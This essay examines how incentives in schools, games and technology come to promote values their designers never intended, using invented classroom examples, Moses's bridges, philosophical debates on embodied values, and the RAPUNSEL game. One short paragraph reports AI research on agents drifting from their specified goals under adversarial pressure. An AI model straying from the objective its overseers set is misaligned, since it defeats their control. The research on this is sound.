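# When well-intentioned systems promote values their designers did not intend

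## What it means for a system to promote an unintended value

People design schools, games, websites and health programmes to serve particular values, such as learning, friendship or health. The rules of any such system also reward some actions more than others, and the most rewarded actions sometimes serve a different value from the one the designers intended. If enough people follow the rewards, the system comes to promote a value that nobody set out to promote.

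In an invented example, a primary school wants its pupils to love reading, so it starts a programme in which each finished book earns a point, with a chart on the classroom wall and a prize at the end of term. A pupil who reads 20 pages an evening would earn one point for spending twelve evenings on a 240-page novel, but six points for spending them on six 40-page books. Within a few weeks, many pupils are picking the thinnest books, and some have abandoned novels they were enjoying.

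The love of reading that the school cared about is a value. Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2003), in *Value Sensitive Design*, defined a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life, with examples ranging from a wise leader to morning tea. Brey (2009), in *Values in Technology and Disclosive Computer Ethics*, reserved the word for general ideals such as justice or privacy, conditions of the world that people find good and want to see realized. He added that people can usually realize a value only to a degree. The points in the reading programme can therefore go wrong without destroying anyone's love of reading, if they serve it less well than the school supposed while serving something else better.

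The programme's *intended value*, the one its designers meant it to serve, is love of reading. Its *realized value*, the one its actual use promotes, is something like getting through as many titles as possible. An *embodied value* belongs to the system as designed, but accounts differ on what this requires. For Brey, a built-in tendency to promote the value is enough. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also requires that the designers intended it.

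The *incentive structure* is everything in the system that makes some actions more rewarding than others. In the school, that means the points, the prize, and the wall chart, which lets the whole class see who is ahead. The number of finished books is a *proxy measure*, a quantity that the school counts in place of a value it cannot count directly. A proxy can be fairly harmless on its own. If a librarian kept a private tally of loans, it would be much the same number and wouldn't reflect the books' length either, but no pupil would change books because of it. The count becomes a problem when the school attaches a prize to it.

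### What counts as a case

*Unintended value drift* is a gap, caused by a system's own incentives, between the value its designers intended and the value it promotes in practice. To show that such a gap exists, an observer has to establish that the designers sincerely held their aim, that some feature of the system rewards something else, and that people's behaviour follows the reward.

The designers' sincerity is often the hardest part to judge from outside. Intel gave each Pentium III processor a digital serial number for security and copy protection, then disabled the feature by default after a public outcry over privacy. As Dixon reported in *Computer Systems and Values* (2001), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum asked whether Intel had overlooked the privacy problem, had hoped nobody would notice, or had decided that security was worth more. The chip would be the same in all three cases,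 but the loss of privacy would be fully unintended only if Intel had overlooked it.

The claim about behaviour needs a comparison, such as loan records from the previous term or a parallel class that earned no points. If the pupils were already choosing thin books before the programme began, the points don't explain that choice.

Several other things can go wrong with a well-meant system, and they call for different remedies. One is misuse. Brey separates the central uses of a product, the frequent and accepted ones that keep people making and buying it, from peripheral uses that depend on them. Driving is a central use of a car, while building a barricade out of cars is peripheral. A teacher who used the wall chart to humiliate slow readers would be using it peripherally, and the school could deal with the teacher. But choosing, finishing and logging books is what the programme is for, and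 the preference for short books arises from that central use. Cheating is a borderline case. Most people would call it misuse if a single pupil broke the rules by logging books he never opened, but if half the class does it, the points are part of the explanation.

A malfunction is easier to exclude. Suppose a programming error makes the school's software credit two points for some books. Fixing the error makes the system work as designed. In the original example, the software already awards every point according to the rule, so making it more reliable would not stop it from rewarding short books.

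Designers can also use good words to hide a harmful aim. Imagine that a publisher of very short books sponsors the programme, chooses the same scoring rule and talks about the love of reading in its brochures. The pupils behave in the same way, but the publisher meant to sell short books all along, so the programme has not drifted from its purpose. An outsider who sees only the rule and the loans cannot tell this programme from the honest one, which is why disputes over real systems are often about what the designers knew and wanted.

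Finally, a society's values can change while a system stays the same. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, note that the balance among the values of a person, a group or a society may shift over time. Parents who once liked the wall chart might come to see it as a breach of their children's privacy. This can be hard to distinguish from a system promoting an unintended value, because technology can itself cause such shifts. van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding technology-induced value change*, gives the example of explainability, which people began to articulate as a value in response to machine-learning systems whose workings they could not see. The difference is whether the system's own incentives caused the mismatch between the system and people's values. If the parents changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the programme, its incentives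 did not cause the mismatch.

### Two senses of drift

Some gaps open slowly, as the word "drift" suggests, but others exist from the first day. The reading programme started out paying six times as much per page for 40-page books as for the 240-page novel, which anyone could have worked out beforehand with simple division.

Now suppose the school does the division and changes the rule to one point for every 40 pages. The novel now earns six points, the same as the six short books together, so the old advantage is gone. For a few weeks pupils read mostly what they like. Then some of them notice that pages with large print and many pictures are quicker to read. They tell their friends, parents buy whole series of such books, and by spring pupils' reading has changed a great deal under the same rule. The opportunity existed at launch, since quick pages earned points faster from the start, but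 people's knowledge of it and their habit of using it grew later. The school could not have calculated before launch how far that would go. The term covers both gaps that are present at launch and gaps that develop later, because incentives produce both.

AI researchers also use "value drift" or "goal drift" to mean a change in an agent's own goals. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes it as a tendency to stray progressively from the objective first specified. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested for it by putting agents with a profit goal under adversarial pressure for 30 simulated steps.

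### Moses's bridges and the origins of the idea

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this worry in 1960, before this vocabulary existed. He wrote that if people use a machine for their own purposes but cannot effectively interfere with it once it is running, they had better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the ...". *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) treats the remark as an early version of the problem of aligning AI with human values.

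For technology in general, the usual starting point is *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), by the political theorist Langdon Winner. Winner argued that people can judge machines and structures by the forms of power and authority they embody as well as by their efficiency. His best-known example was about two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, outside New York City, which crossed the parkways that Robert Moses built for private cars from the 1920s. In Winner's telling, Moses deliberately had the overpasses built low to keep buses off the parkways, and so keep poor and black New Yorkers, who depended on buses, away from places like Jones Beach.

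If Winner was right, Moses used the bridges to exclude people on purpose, so the most famous example in the field is not a case of unintended drift. But the story is disputed. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, the sociologist Joerges (1999) traced it to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses and found that Caro's evidence for the motive consisted of two interviews. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses. The other was with a regional planner who had noticed how low one bridge looked, bought a yardstick, measured the next one at eleven feet at the kerb, and drawn his own conclusion about Moses's motive.

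Joerges also offered a more mundane explanation. American parkways routinely excluded buses and trucks, a practice dating from the horse-drawn traffic of the nineteenth century, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to. Higher bridges would have been expensive and served no permitted vehicle. People could also reach the shore without the parkways, since Long Island had a railway and a fairly dense network of ordinary roads.

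Later measurements weaken Joerges's argument. *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (Planetizen, 2021) reports that the historian Thomas Campanella compared the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the time, and found that the clearances on the Southern State were substantially lower. A ban on buses cannot explain the difference, because Joerges himself says almost every parkway had one. The low clearances still do not show what Moses's motive was, and Joerges notes that Moses took care to fit each bridge to its surroundings. The story of deliberate exclusion probably has more support than Joerges allowed, but less than the many writers who repeat it as fact assume.

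Brey's version of the example relies on facts about the overpass and its surroundings, not on the builder's motive. He imagines an overpass 180 centimetres high, which blocks anything taller. If it crosses the main road to an island from a city where buses are taller than that and cars generally are not, it blocks the buses. If buses are also the main transport of black residents while most white residents own cars, the overpass lets one group through easily and turns the other away, whatever its builder intended. Joerges's point about other routes still counts against this version when someone applies it to the real Long Island, because the easier it was to reach the beach by train, the less the bridges can have excluded anyone. Writers still use the example, including Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), who return to it before analysing social media algorithms.

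In 1996 Nissenbaum and the computer scientist Batya Friedman published a study of bias in computer systems, by which they meant systematic and unfair discrimination against some people. One of their examples, as Brey retells it, was a database for matching organ donors with patients that favoured whoever appeared on the first screen of results. This can happen without anyone disliking the patients on the second screen, if the list is too long for one screen and the person reading it is in a hurry. Friedman and Nissenbaum also distinguished "emergent" bias, which arises in the context of use, from bias that comes from existing institutions or from technical constraints. Nissenbaum later concluded more generally, in a passage that Dixon quotes from *How Computer Systems Embody Values* (2001), that systems will embody values whether or not anyone wants them to, and that engineers who ignore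 those values risk leaving them to chance.

Friedman's answer was value sensitive design, an approach under development since the mid-1990s that asks designers to take account of human values throughout the design of a technology. In the 2003 paper, Friedman and colleagues reject both the idea that designers simply inscribe values in a technology and the idea that social forces alone supply them. A technology's features make some values easier to serve and others harder, but how people use it also depends on what they are trying to do. A screwdriver is good for turning screws and can also dig up weeds, but it works poorly as a ladle. An online calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail supports accountability within an organization but makes privacy difficult. Similarly, the reading programme's points encourage pupils to choose short books, but a pupil who is deep in a long novel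 and does not care about the prize can ignore them.

Design methods of this kind assume that somebody who notices a problem can act on it. Wong (2025), in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, objects that these methods usually leave out the organizations and governance structures that shape what technology workers can do about values. In the school, a teacher might notice the problem with the points in the first week but have no say over the rule.

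## Whether a system can embody a value that nobody intended

When a reading programme leads pupils to prefer short books against its designers' wishes, that preference is clearly a realized value. Philosophers disagree about whether it is also an embodied value, one that belongs to the programme as designed. The answer bears on whether the fault lies in the programme, in the pupils or in the school that adopted it.

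In a second invented case, a company makes a maths game for schools and sincerely wants pupils to help one another. Each solved puzzle earns a star, and a screen at the front of the room ranks the class by stars. A pupil who stops to explain a puzzle loses time and may help a classmate overtake her. After a month, pupils have learned from the game to treat one another as rivals, which the company did not intend. They shield their tablets with their arms, and the ones who used to explain puzzles have stopped.

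### Designing for a value and succeeding

Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, developed an account on which this game does not embody rivalry. Like Miller in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, they start from the view that if a thing is valuable in some respect, people have reasons to respond to it favourably, for instance by admiring or using it. The reverse does not hold, because some reasons for responding favourably to a thing have nothing to do with its value.

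Suppose a woman has promised her old bicycle to a friend. She now has a reason to protect it from thieves, but that reason comes from her promise and would be just as strong if she had promised a lamp. Philosophers call this the "wrong kind of reasons" problem. To show that an object embodies a value, one must find reasons that come from the object itself.

Van de Poel rejects intended value as a test of whether a system embodies a value, because designers can aim at safety and still build something dangerous. He also rejects realized value, because outcomes can come from misuse or bad luck. If a self-driving car kills several people in one freak accident, the deaths do not show that the car is unsafe as designed. Realized values also become known only once people are using the system, and a buyer or regulator may want to judge it sooner.

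The test he and Kroes propose instead has two conditions and a link between them. An artifact embodies a value if:

1. its designers designed it for that value;
2. using it is conducive to that value;
3. it is conducive to the value because they designed it for that value.

The link excludes lucky accidents. It concerns proper use, which follows the plan that designers pass on to users, in normal circumstances. A dike can therefore embody safety even if an unprecedented storm floods the land behind it. Van de Poel applies the same test to rules. The Dutch rule that drivers keep to the right embodies traffic safety, because people made it for that purpose and the roads are safer when everyone follows it. This matters for the maths game because its stars and ranking are rules as much as software.

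Van de Poel tests the account on four examples. A sea dike clearly meets its conditions, since engineers design it to protect people from flooding and it does. Kroes and van de Poel add, in a passage Miller quotes, that a dike's function can hardly be separated from the value of safety. A knife may help someone eat well and stay healthy, but its function is to cut, not to promote health.

A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody the disvalue (negative value) of killing, because its designers did not intend it for that use. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody human well-being, even though its designers meant it to serve that value, because it does not work.

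The hard case is a recommender system, software that picks items for each user. Its makers want to serve their customers, but it systematically contributes to echo chambers, in which people mostly meet opinions like their own. Van de Poel identifies the disvalues at stake as disrespect and untruth. Nobody designed for them, so by his test the system does not embody them, and he admits that this might look like the wrong answer. The recommender does harm when users follow its suggestions as its makers hoped, unlike the bread knife, which kills only when someone departs from the plan for using it. The maths game resembles the recommender, because pupils become rivals by playing it properly.

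### Van de Poel's defence of the intention condition

Van de Poel keeps the intention requirement, even though dropping it would solve the problem, because people can use almost anything for bad ends. If every possible use counted, the bread knife would embody killing, and artifacts in general would embody far too many values.

This is a good reason to exclude misuse, but not clearly a reason to require that designers intended the value. Under Brey's distinction between central and peripheral uses, a bread knife does not embody killing, since killing is not one of its central uses. But the distinction does not rule out that a recommender embodies the echo chambers it creates. One could therefore use intentions and customs to decide which uses count, and the effects of those uses to decide which values the artifact embodies. Artifacts would then embody more values than van de Poel would like.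 Cars, for example, would embody pollution as well as mobility, though many people would accept that.

Van de Poel's solution relies on redesign, which in his sense includes the work of users. When users find a new way of using an object and pass it on to others, they have designed a new use plan, even if the object stays the same. An unintended benefit can therefore become an embodied value once people notice it and start using the object for its sake. If a system keeps producing an unintended disvalue, however, its designers at some point acquire a duty to prevent it. In his view, until they prevent it, the system fails to embody the opposite value but does not embody the disvalue, so the recommender fails to embody truth without embodying untruth.

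By the same reasoning, the maths game fails to embody cooperation. That is correct, and it may be the most useful thing for the company to hear, since cooperation was its aim. But this description doesn't distinguish the game from a pocket calculator, which also fails to embody cooperation but doesn't lead pupils to hide their work. To distinguish them, van de Poel has to point to a duty that the game's makers have and the calculator's makers lack, and that duty arises from the rivalry the game systematically produces. His explanation therefore still depends on the harmful tendency, although he declines to call it an embodied disvalue.

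### Klenk's objections

The philosopher Michael Klenk has argued that the problem is more fundamental than one awkward example. In *Artifacts and affordances*, Tollon (2021) restates Klenk's objections and largely agrees with them.

Klenk first objects that the account fixes an artifact's value at its creation. Nobody can later change what the designers intended, so under the account an artifact can only lose that value, which happens when it stops serving its purpose. Yet people often use a technology for purposes its makers never considered, such as listening to religious sermons on portable cassette players. Klenk thinks the values such objects embody can change along with their use.

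Van de Poel's idea of a new use plan answers part of this, and he also allows that an AI system that adapts can lose a value its designers gave it. But the idea has the odd implication that the maths game could come to embody rivalry without any change in how pupils behave. This would happen if a teacher noticed the rivalry, liked it, and started recommending the game to colleagues as a weekly contest, because that would be a new use plan. As long as everyone regretted the rivalry, the game would not embody it.

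Klenk also objects that nobody can tell a designer's intentions from the object alone. A designer who chooses wood might want to save money, buy from local suppliers or make the object pleasant to touch, and the finished object would look the same in each case. Design documents sometimes help. Miller mentions a computer game for teaching girls to program whose documents explicitly named autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. But such records are often private or lost, and the long argument over Moses's bridges shows how little a structure reveals about its designer's intentions. This objection is still weaker than the first, because a fact can exist even if it is hard to discover. Klenk himself does not regard the difficulty as a refutation.

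Even with perfect records, it would be unclear whose intentions count. Klenk imagines a designer who documents her aims for a prototype, and a manufacturer who copies it exactly but documents different aims. The two objects are physically identical, so it is strange for them to embody different values. The same problem arises when several people shape a single product. In the company that makes the maths game, an educational designer may have wanted cooperation while a marketing manager asked for the ranking because competition sells. Kroes and van de Poel's conditions do not settle which of them was "the designer".

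### Affordances

Klenk's alternative uses the psychologist James Gibson's concept of an *affordance*, which is an action that an object makes likelier for certain people in certain circumstances. For example, a flat, rigid surface affords sitting if it is at knee height, which is different for an adult and a child. An affordance therefore depends on both the object and the person, but it exists even if nobody acts on it, so an empty chair still affords sitting.

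On Klenk's account, an artifact embodies a value if and only if it gives some group of people, in some conditions, an ability that there is reason to welcome or to oppose. The value is positive if there is reason to welcome the ability and negative if there is reason to oppose it. The designer's intentions make no difference. An AK-47 makes killing easy, which there is strong reason to oppose, so it embodies a negative value even if its designer thought only of defending his country. Embodied values can also change over time, because people's abilities and circumstances change.

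This looks like a straightforward answer to the hard case. The recommender makes it easy to spend an evening among people who agree with you. The maths game lets pupils see exactly who is ahead and protect their own places by withholding help. If there is reason to oppose these abilities, the systems embody disvalues that nobody intended.

Van de Poel's worry about too many values applies strongly again here. Klenk discusses a comic film about a man who murders his victim with a spoon, which takes many years. Strictly speaking, then, spoons afford killing. To distinguish spoons from rifles, Klenk proposes grading affordances by how many people gain the ability, how likely they are to succeed in normal circumstances if they try, and how normal those circumstances are. A spoon rates very low on likelihood of success. He concedes that "normal" can't be defined without value judgements, but hopes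 that a rough, practical understanding will be enough.

Grading of this kind is not quite enough for the maths game, though. Klenk specifies that an affordance makes an outcome more likely provided that the person is aiming at it. In an ordinary lesson, any pupil who tries to withhold help will succeed, and any pupil who tries to explain a puzzle to a neighbour will often succeed too, so Klenk's questions do little to separate rivalry from cooperation. The game's stars and ranking separate them by rewarding rivalry and penalizing cooperation, which gives pupils who arrived with no wish to compete a reason to do so.

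To describe this difference, Tollon proposes grading affordances by their *force*, according to whether they merely invite an action or come closer to demanding it. A glass of water affords drinking to everyone who can lift it, but it attracts a thirsty person much more than one who has just drunk. Force depends partly on human psychology. British workplace pensions are his example of how much a design can change behaviour without changing anyone's financial incentives. When employers began to enrol workers automatically, workers could still choose whether to take part, but it now took effort to leave rather than to join. Participation among eligible private-sector workers rose by 37 percentage points.

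Tollon's main illustration is less convincing because it brings the designers' intentions back in. He says that an AK-47 demands lethal use more than a small handgun does, because its makers designed it to be as lethal as possible, while a handgun might be meant only for self-defence. Measuring force by behaviour would be more consistent. For example, the company could run the maths game in two similar classes, one with the ranking on the screen and one without, and count how often pupils explain puzzles to each other. It could do this with a prototype, so a judgement based on force would not have to wait for the launch. Having to wait was one of van de Poel's complaints about realized value.

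### The case for neutrality

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for values in artifacts. According to the *neutrality thesis*, only people and their actions are good or bad, and a technology is merely a means. Pitt (2014) defends this thesis most explicitly, in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"*. In Miller's reconstruction, Pitt argues that talk of embodied values is trivial unless we can identify those values by observing the artifact, and that we cannot.

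Pitt invites anyone who disagrees to look at a blueprint of one of Moses's overpasses and point to the value. The bridge's height and the roadbed's depth are both numbers, and nothing on the paper marks one as a human value and the other as engineering. In the finished bridge, Pitt sees only bricks and pavement, and he asks of the values, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?" He adds that people find different values in the same object. The football stadium at his university may mean prestige to the president and a step towards a professional career to a player. The consequences don't settle the matter either. If low bridges had led manufacturers to sell lower buses, those buses would have carried black New Yorkers to the beach despite Moses's supposed barrier.

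Pitt can accept that technology has effects. Tollon describes a weaker version of the thesis, due to Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn, that allows for this. In their example, a terrorist presses a button on a suitcase. Whether the suitcase contains an atomic bomb makes an enormous difference to what he has done, so objects can affect the moral evaluation of an action without having values of their own.

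Neutrality of this kind fits the maths game rather well. The ranking code sorts a list of numbers, and the same code could sort library books by publication date. A class of close friends might treat the ranking as a joke. Somebody at the company chose to include it, a teacher chose to display it, and the pupils chose how to respond. A defender of neutrality can say that only these choices need evaluating, and that blaming the game only helps people avoid responsibility for them. Pitt makes the second claim explicitly.

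Miller replies that the neutrality thesis is open to the same charge, since arms dealers avoid responsibility by calling their weapons neutral tools. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also notes that the thesis is comfortable for inventors, who can leave the consequences to the users.

Miller first responds to Pitt's main argument by denying that a value has to be visible to be present. Bars that divide a city bench into separate seats keep homeless people from lying down, and they work partly because most passers-by never think about them. He then argues that observers can find values in artifacts by reasoning about what they see, as scientists do when they interpret an experiment. He proposes that an artifact embodies a value if a function laden with that value requires certain physical features and nothing else reasonably justifies those features.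 People can interpret the stadium in various ways, but not in any way they like, because a university that did not care about football would have built something smaller.

Pitt accepts that technology reflects human decisions, but he considers this trivial because everything else people make does too. Miller replies that values built into material things outlast the people who put them there. He argues that attitudes to race in America have changed greatly since Moses's day, but the low bridges still stand. Making the New York subway accessible to disabled people would mean digging up much of it.

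These arguments are strongest where somebody had a purpose. The bars on the bench fit Miller's principle because it is hard to think of another reason for them. The ranking in the maths game does not fit it, because the company could reasonably justify the ranking as a way to make progress visible and keep pupils interested. Durability is also less of an obstacle when a company can remove a feature overnight with an update. Miller discusses unintended effects, such as a computer camera that followed a white woman's face but not a black man's. He suggests that failures like this may reveal their makers' tacit judgements about which users matter, and notes that they fall outside his principle. The maths game, however, may not reflect even a tacit preference for rivalry, because the company may only have failed to foresee how children would react.

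### Functions nobody planned

Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, agrees with Miller that technology can be value-laden but finds his replies to Pitt inadequate. Miller's bench example shows only that a value can be hard to notice, which is compatible with Pitt's demand that somebody be able to identify it. Miller also points out that a danger sign needs certain physical properties to express its warning, but Pitt can answer that the metal and paint are the same whatever people read into them.

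Heyndels objects that Pitt's question about colours and weights treats artifacts as if they were nothing but physical objects. A complete physical description of a hammer would give its mass and shape, but we couldn't tell from it whether the hammer was good or broken without knowing what a hammer is for. Biologists routinely identify functions, as when they explain that hearts exist because they pump blood, and people don't find these functions mysterious just because they have no colour.

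An object can have a function that nobody intended. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not mean dynamite for killing people, but its use for killing helps explain why people kept making it. The sociologist Robert Merton called functions that go unnoticed "latent functions". Heyndels gives the example of a totem pole that strengthens a tribe's sense of identity. The members may never have planned or noticed this, yet it can be part of why they keep the pole. Heyndels concludes that unintended harmful functions can make a technology value-laden, just as intended ones can.

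His distinction suggests asking why the maths game still has its ranking. If rivalry keeps pupils logging in, and the company keeps the ranking because usage is high without asking why, then rivalry helps to explain the ranking's survival and has become one of its functions, although nobody chose it. If the ranking survives only because no one has got round to removing it, rivalry is just a side effect. This standard is more demanding than Klenk's, since an ability alone would not be enough, and less demanding than van de Poel's, since no one has to aim at the value. One difficulty is that in the first weeks after a launch, the game may already be spoiling friendships, but rivalry would not yet count as a function because it has not had time to help keep the ranking in place.

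### Whether values are the kind of thing one can embed

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio object to the shared assumption that people can put values into artifacts. For them, a value is something people consider important. Values such as equality and privacy are social ideas that people reinterpret, sometimes over centuries. They argue that a computer program, considered by itself, is a series of zeros and ones, so it makes no sense to look for values inside it or to treat them as fixed items that a programmer can insert.

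Johnson and Verdicchio illustrate this with an experiment by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, who placed an advertisement for jobs in science and technology on a social network. The advertisement was explicitly designed to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. The network sold each advertising slot in an automatic auction. Young women are especially valuable to companies that sell consumer products, so reaching them cost more, and the system kept costs down by showing the job advertisement mostly to men. Johnson and Verdicchio hold that the bias arose from the code together with the advertisers' bids and the commercial habits behind them, rather than from the code alone.

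They therefore recommend thinking of AI as a *sociotechnical system*, which includes both the software and the people and institutions around it. They also endorse the idea of *co-production*, that technology and society shape each other, so a technology can change what a value means to people. In the maths class, pupils may start to see explaining a puzzle as cheating. The game would then have changed their idea of helping as well as how much they help.

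Iron Dome, Israel's anti-missile system, is another example. Its designers would say that it defends Israeli lives, while others see it as a tool of domination. When Hamas finds a way to get missiles past it, the system stops protecting people, although nobody has changed its code. Johnson and Verdicchio ask whether the value has then somehow left the machine.

Van de Poel can partly answer by noting that embodied values are not always realized. A system can still embody protection when an unusual attack defeats it, just as a dike can when a freak storm overwhelms it. He also applies his account to whole sociotechnical systems, not only their software. But he cannot easily answer the point about disagreement, because he requires designers to aim at a value, and opposing groups may name quite different values for the same system.

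Johnson and Verdicchio's objection to Klenk, that he should not locate affordances in the object because they depend on users as much as on objects, seems less serious. A mushroom is poisonous only to the creatures it would harm if they ate it, but we still call it poisonous. Brey's overpass blocks buses only where they are taller than the overpass, and Klenk can likewise attribute an affordance to a ranking that breeds rivalry only among children who care about their position. Johnson and Verdicchio also grant that artifacts have characteristics that lead people to attribute values to them. Their objection still holds as a warning about remedies. If the job advertisement fails to reach women because of what other advertisers will pay, checking the code for prejudice will find nothing, and rewriting it may not be enough.

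### What the choice of view changes

The dispute remains unresolved. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), in *The Ethics of Technology*, revisited Pitt's defence of neutrality and assessed his debate with David Morrow over embodied values and moral responsibility. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, cites his own account and Klenk's as two explanations of why the values that designers embed are more likely to be realized in use. Klenk had allowed that intentions and affordances might both give artifacts their values.

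In that chapter van de Poel also recommends testing prototypes for unintended consequences and continuing to watch for them after launch. He mentions products that designers make energy-efficient for the sake of sustainability. These products are cheaper to run, so people may use them more, and the extra use can cancel the energy saving. The feature meant to serve sustainability then undermines it, and the designers could not detect this in advance from their good intentions or from a faultless product.

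Nearly everyone in the debate could therefore agree that the company should try the maths game in a classroom first, but they would differ over what to look for. *From design intentions to critical practice* (Pozzi and Tacq, 2024) describes value sensitive design as flowing "top-down", from a set of intended ethical impacts to technical specifications. A company that tested only against such a list would check for cooperation and find little. Because rivalry was not on the list, the company might conclude that the game needed a chat function. A company that followed Klenk and Tollon would record what the game makes easy and how strongly it attracts pupils to each action, whether or not anyone had wanted it, and would be much more likely to notice the ranking.

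## Cooperation and competition in the scoring of educational games

RAPUNSEL is a real counterpart to the invented maths game, but its designers gave much more thought to scoring. Researchers at three American universities developed the networked computer game in the early 2000s to teach middle-school girls the programming language Java. Players wrote code to make their characters perform increasingly complex dances. Flanagan, Howe and Nissenbaum (2005) explain in *New Design Methods for Activist Gaming* that the team blamed the shortage of women in computing partly on the way schools taught science. The team guessed that girls might learn programming more readily in a sociable setting, and cooperation became one of the project's aims early on.

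To make cooperation possible, the designers gave players virtual "notebooks" in which they could write and collect pieces of code and carry them around the game. Flanagan and colleagues point out that the notebooks only enabled players to share code. The scoring was supposed to motivate them to share it. A player earned points for writing original code, several more each time another player viewed it, and many more when another player borrowed and used it.

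The distinction between enabling and motivating is sensible. Scratch, a website where children learn to code by making games and stories, also lets them publish their work. When the Community Data Science Collective studied it, more than 40 million children had opened accounts, but they had shared less than a third of their projects publicly.

Flanagan (2005), who led RAPUNSEL's game design, describes the game's rewards more fully in her doctoral thesis. Players earned "PeepPoints" for completing lessons, with more for more advanced ones, and could spend them on music, secrets and decorations. A separate currency, "Creds", measured reputation. A player earned Creds when somebody else used a dance or piece of music she had made, and her name stayed attached to each move so that she would get the credit. The game also had dance competitions, and a forum where players voted to rank one another's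 moves.

The team deliberately included competitive features to suit several styles of play. A player could enter contests, share code or work alone. In *Troubling 'Games for Girls'* (2005), Flanagan warned against treating girls as a single category with the same preferences.

### What RAPUNSEL shows

RAPUNSEL is good evidence that designers can treat a score as a way to serve a value before launch, but not that the score worked. Flanagan and colleagues give no figures for how often players shared code or whether sharing helped them learn. When Flanagan submitted her thesis, the game was still unfinished, and she relied on informal feedback from children who tried prototypes. Most of these children lived at or below the poverty line in New York City. The testers said they enjoyed the game, but they also showed growing interest in conflict and fighting.

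RAPUNSEL's designers wrote that a game's reward system is often closely tied to the values it expresses. Flanagan, in a checklist for designers, asks how a game balances competition and cooperation, and warns against building in new values that conflict with the project's own. These general warnings don't show that the designers foresaw points undermining cooperation, because neither text discusses how RAPUNSEL's own scoring might backfire.

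The scoring rule may have promoted values its designers did not intend partly by giving points to players whose code other people wanted. Under the rule as described, a player who spent an hour helping a friend find a mistake would earn nothing unless the friend borrowed some of her code, while a player who published a flashy dance that everyone copied would earn many points. The number of times others borrow a player's code is a proxy for cooperation, but it may reflect popularity just as well.

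The team's method, in which designers list the relevant values, translate them into features and check the result, later became part of a university course. In *Instructional Methods and Curricula for "Values Conscious Design"*, Belman, Flanagan and Nissenbaum report that students often lost sight of their original values while dealing with technical problems. One group set out to make a game about racial tension at a high school but ended up with what a student called "a rumble game", in which black and white pupils fought each other in a field. Another student, who had worked on a game about the same subject, said it was difficult because people associate most games with winning.

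### How one player's success affects another's

The psychologist Morton Deutsch's 1949 theory of *interdependence* helps to explain why a wish for cooperation can lose out in this way. Interdependence describes whether one person's success raises, lowers or doesn't change another's chance of success. If the whole class wins a treat for collecting 500 stars, each pupil's star brings everyone closer to it, and interdependence is positive. If only the pupil with the most stars wins, it is negative. If each pupil has a personal target and sees only a private total, there is no interdependence.

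Deutsch argued that positive and negative interdependence lead people to treat each other differently. When a classmate solves a puzzle that counts towards the shared 500, you have reason to be pleased because you no longer need to solve it yourself. You also have reason to take her advice, since she has no interest in misleading you. When you are competing for one prize, her success doesn't help you, and you have reason to distrust her advice. Deutsch added that cooperation and competition each tend to have effects that produce more of the same. Competition breeds suspicion, for instance, and suspicious people are more likely to treat the next situation as a competition. If he was right, a game that is only mildly competitive at launch could become more so without any change to its rules.

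He tested the theory on students in a psychology course, divided into groups of five. In some groups, all five members would receive the same grade, which depended on how their group ranked against others. In the rest, each student's grade depended on how his contribution ranked within his group. The groups with a shared grade were friendlier, communicated better and produced better work. But those groups were still competing with one another, so the experiment compared competition between groups with competition within them, and did not test what happens without competition.

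The educational researchers David and Roger Johnson built on Deutsch's theory and spent decades collecting experiments on cooperative, competitive and individual learning. In their 1989 review, students who cooperated outperformed students who competed by about two-thirds of a standard deviation on average, enough to move a typical student from the middle of a class to about the top quarter. The advantage over students who worked alone was almost as large. These averages cover very different tasks and ages, and a cooperative lesson usually involves more than a shared score. The Johnsons insist that each group member must also be accountable for learning the material, because otherwise some will leave the work to others.

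Many games mix cooperation and competition. Flanagan also designed *[six.circles]*, a two-player game for an HIV awareness exhibition. Each player earns points by assembling shapes into circles, and one of them generally wins. A virus spreads through the shapes and ruins them for both players unless they make sacrifices to contain it. The players compete for points, but because of the virus, each has a reason to want the other to play responsibly.

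### What it costs to help

A simple example shows how a scoring rule can affect helping. Suppose a player in a programming game stops to help a classmate. The time she spends lowers her own score by 1 point, but her help raises the classmate's score by 6, so their combined score rises by 5.

If each player keeps her own points, the helper loses 1 point by helping. She may well help anyway, out of kindness or because she likes explaining things.

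If a team of four pools its points and splits the total equally, the extra 5 points from helping come to 1.25 each, so the helper gains too. This assumes that the team shares the loss of 1 point as well as the gain of 6. If helping instead takes effort that never appears in the score, such as part of her lunch break, she bears the whole loss of 1 herself and receives a quarter of the 6 points, or 1.5. She still gains 0.5, but on a team of more than six she would lose by helping.

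Pooling can also weaken a player's reason to do her own work. If a puzzle earns 3 points and takes 1 point's worth of effort, a player working alone gains by solving it. In a team of four that splits points equally, she gets only 0.75 of a point, which is less than her effort. The Johnsons' principle of individual accountability is meant to prevent this problem.

RAPUNSEL's designers rewarded players directly for sharing. If the bonus for sharing is *r* points, the sharer's score changes by *r* − 1, so sharing raises it whenever *r* is greater than 1.

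Now suppose the designers add a leaderboard, and players care about their positions. The helper gains *r* − 1 points while the classmate gains 6, so the helper's lead over the classmate changes by *r* − 7, which is positive only if *r* exceeds 7. With a bonus of 3, the helper gains 2 points but falls 4 points relative to the classmate.

The leaderboard mainly discourages students from helping close rivals. Helping earns the helper 2 points and her classmate 6, so the helper loses ground to that classmate but gains 2 points on everyone else. If the helper has 50 points and the classmate has 20, they finish on 52 and 26, and the helper keeps her place. If the classmate has 47, they finish on 52 and 53, and the helper drops a place.

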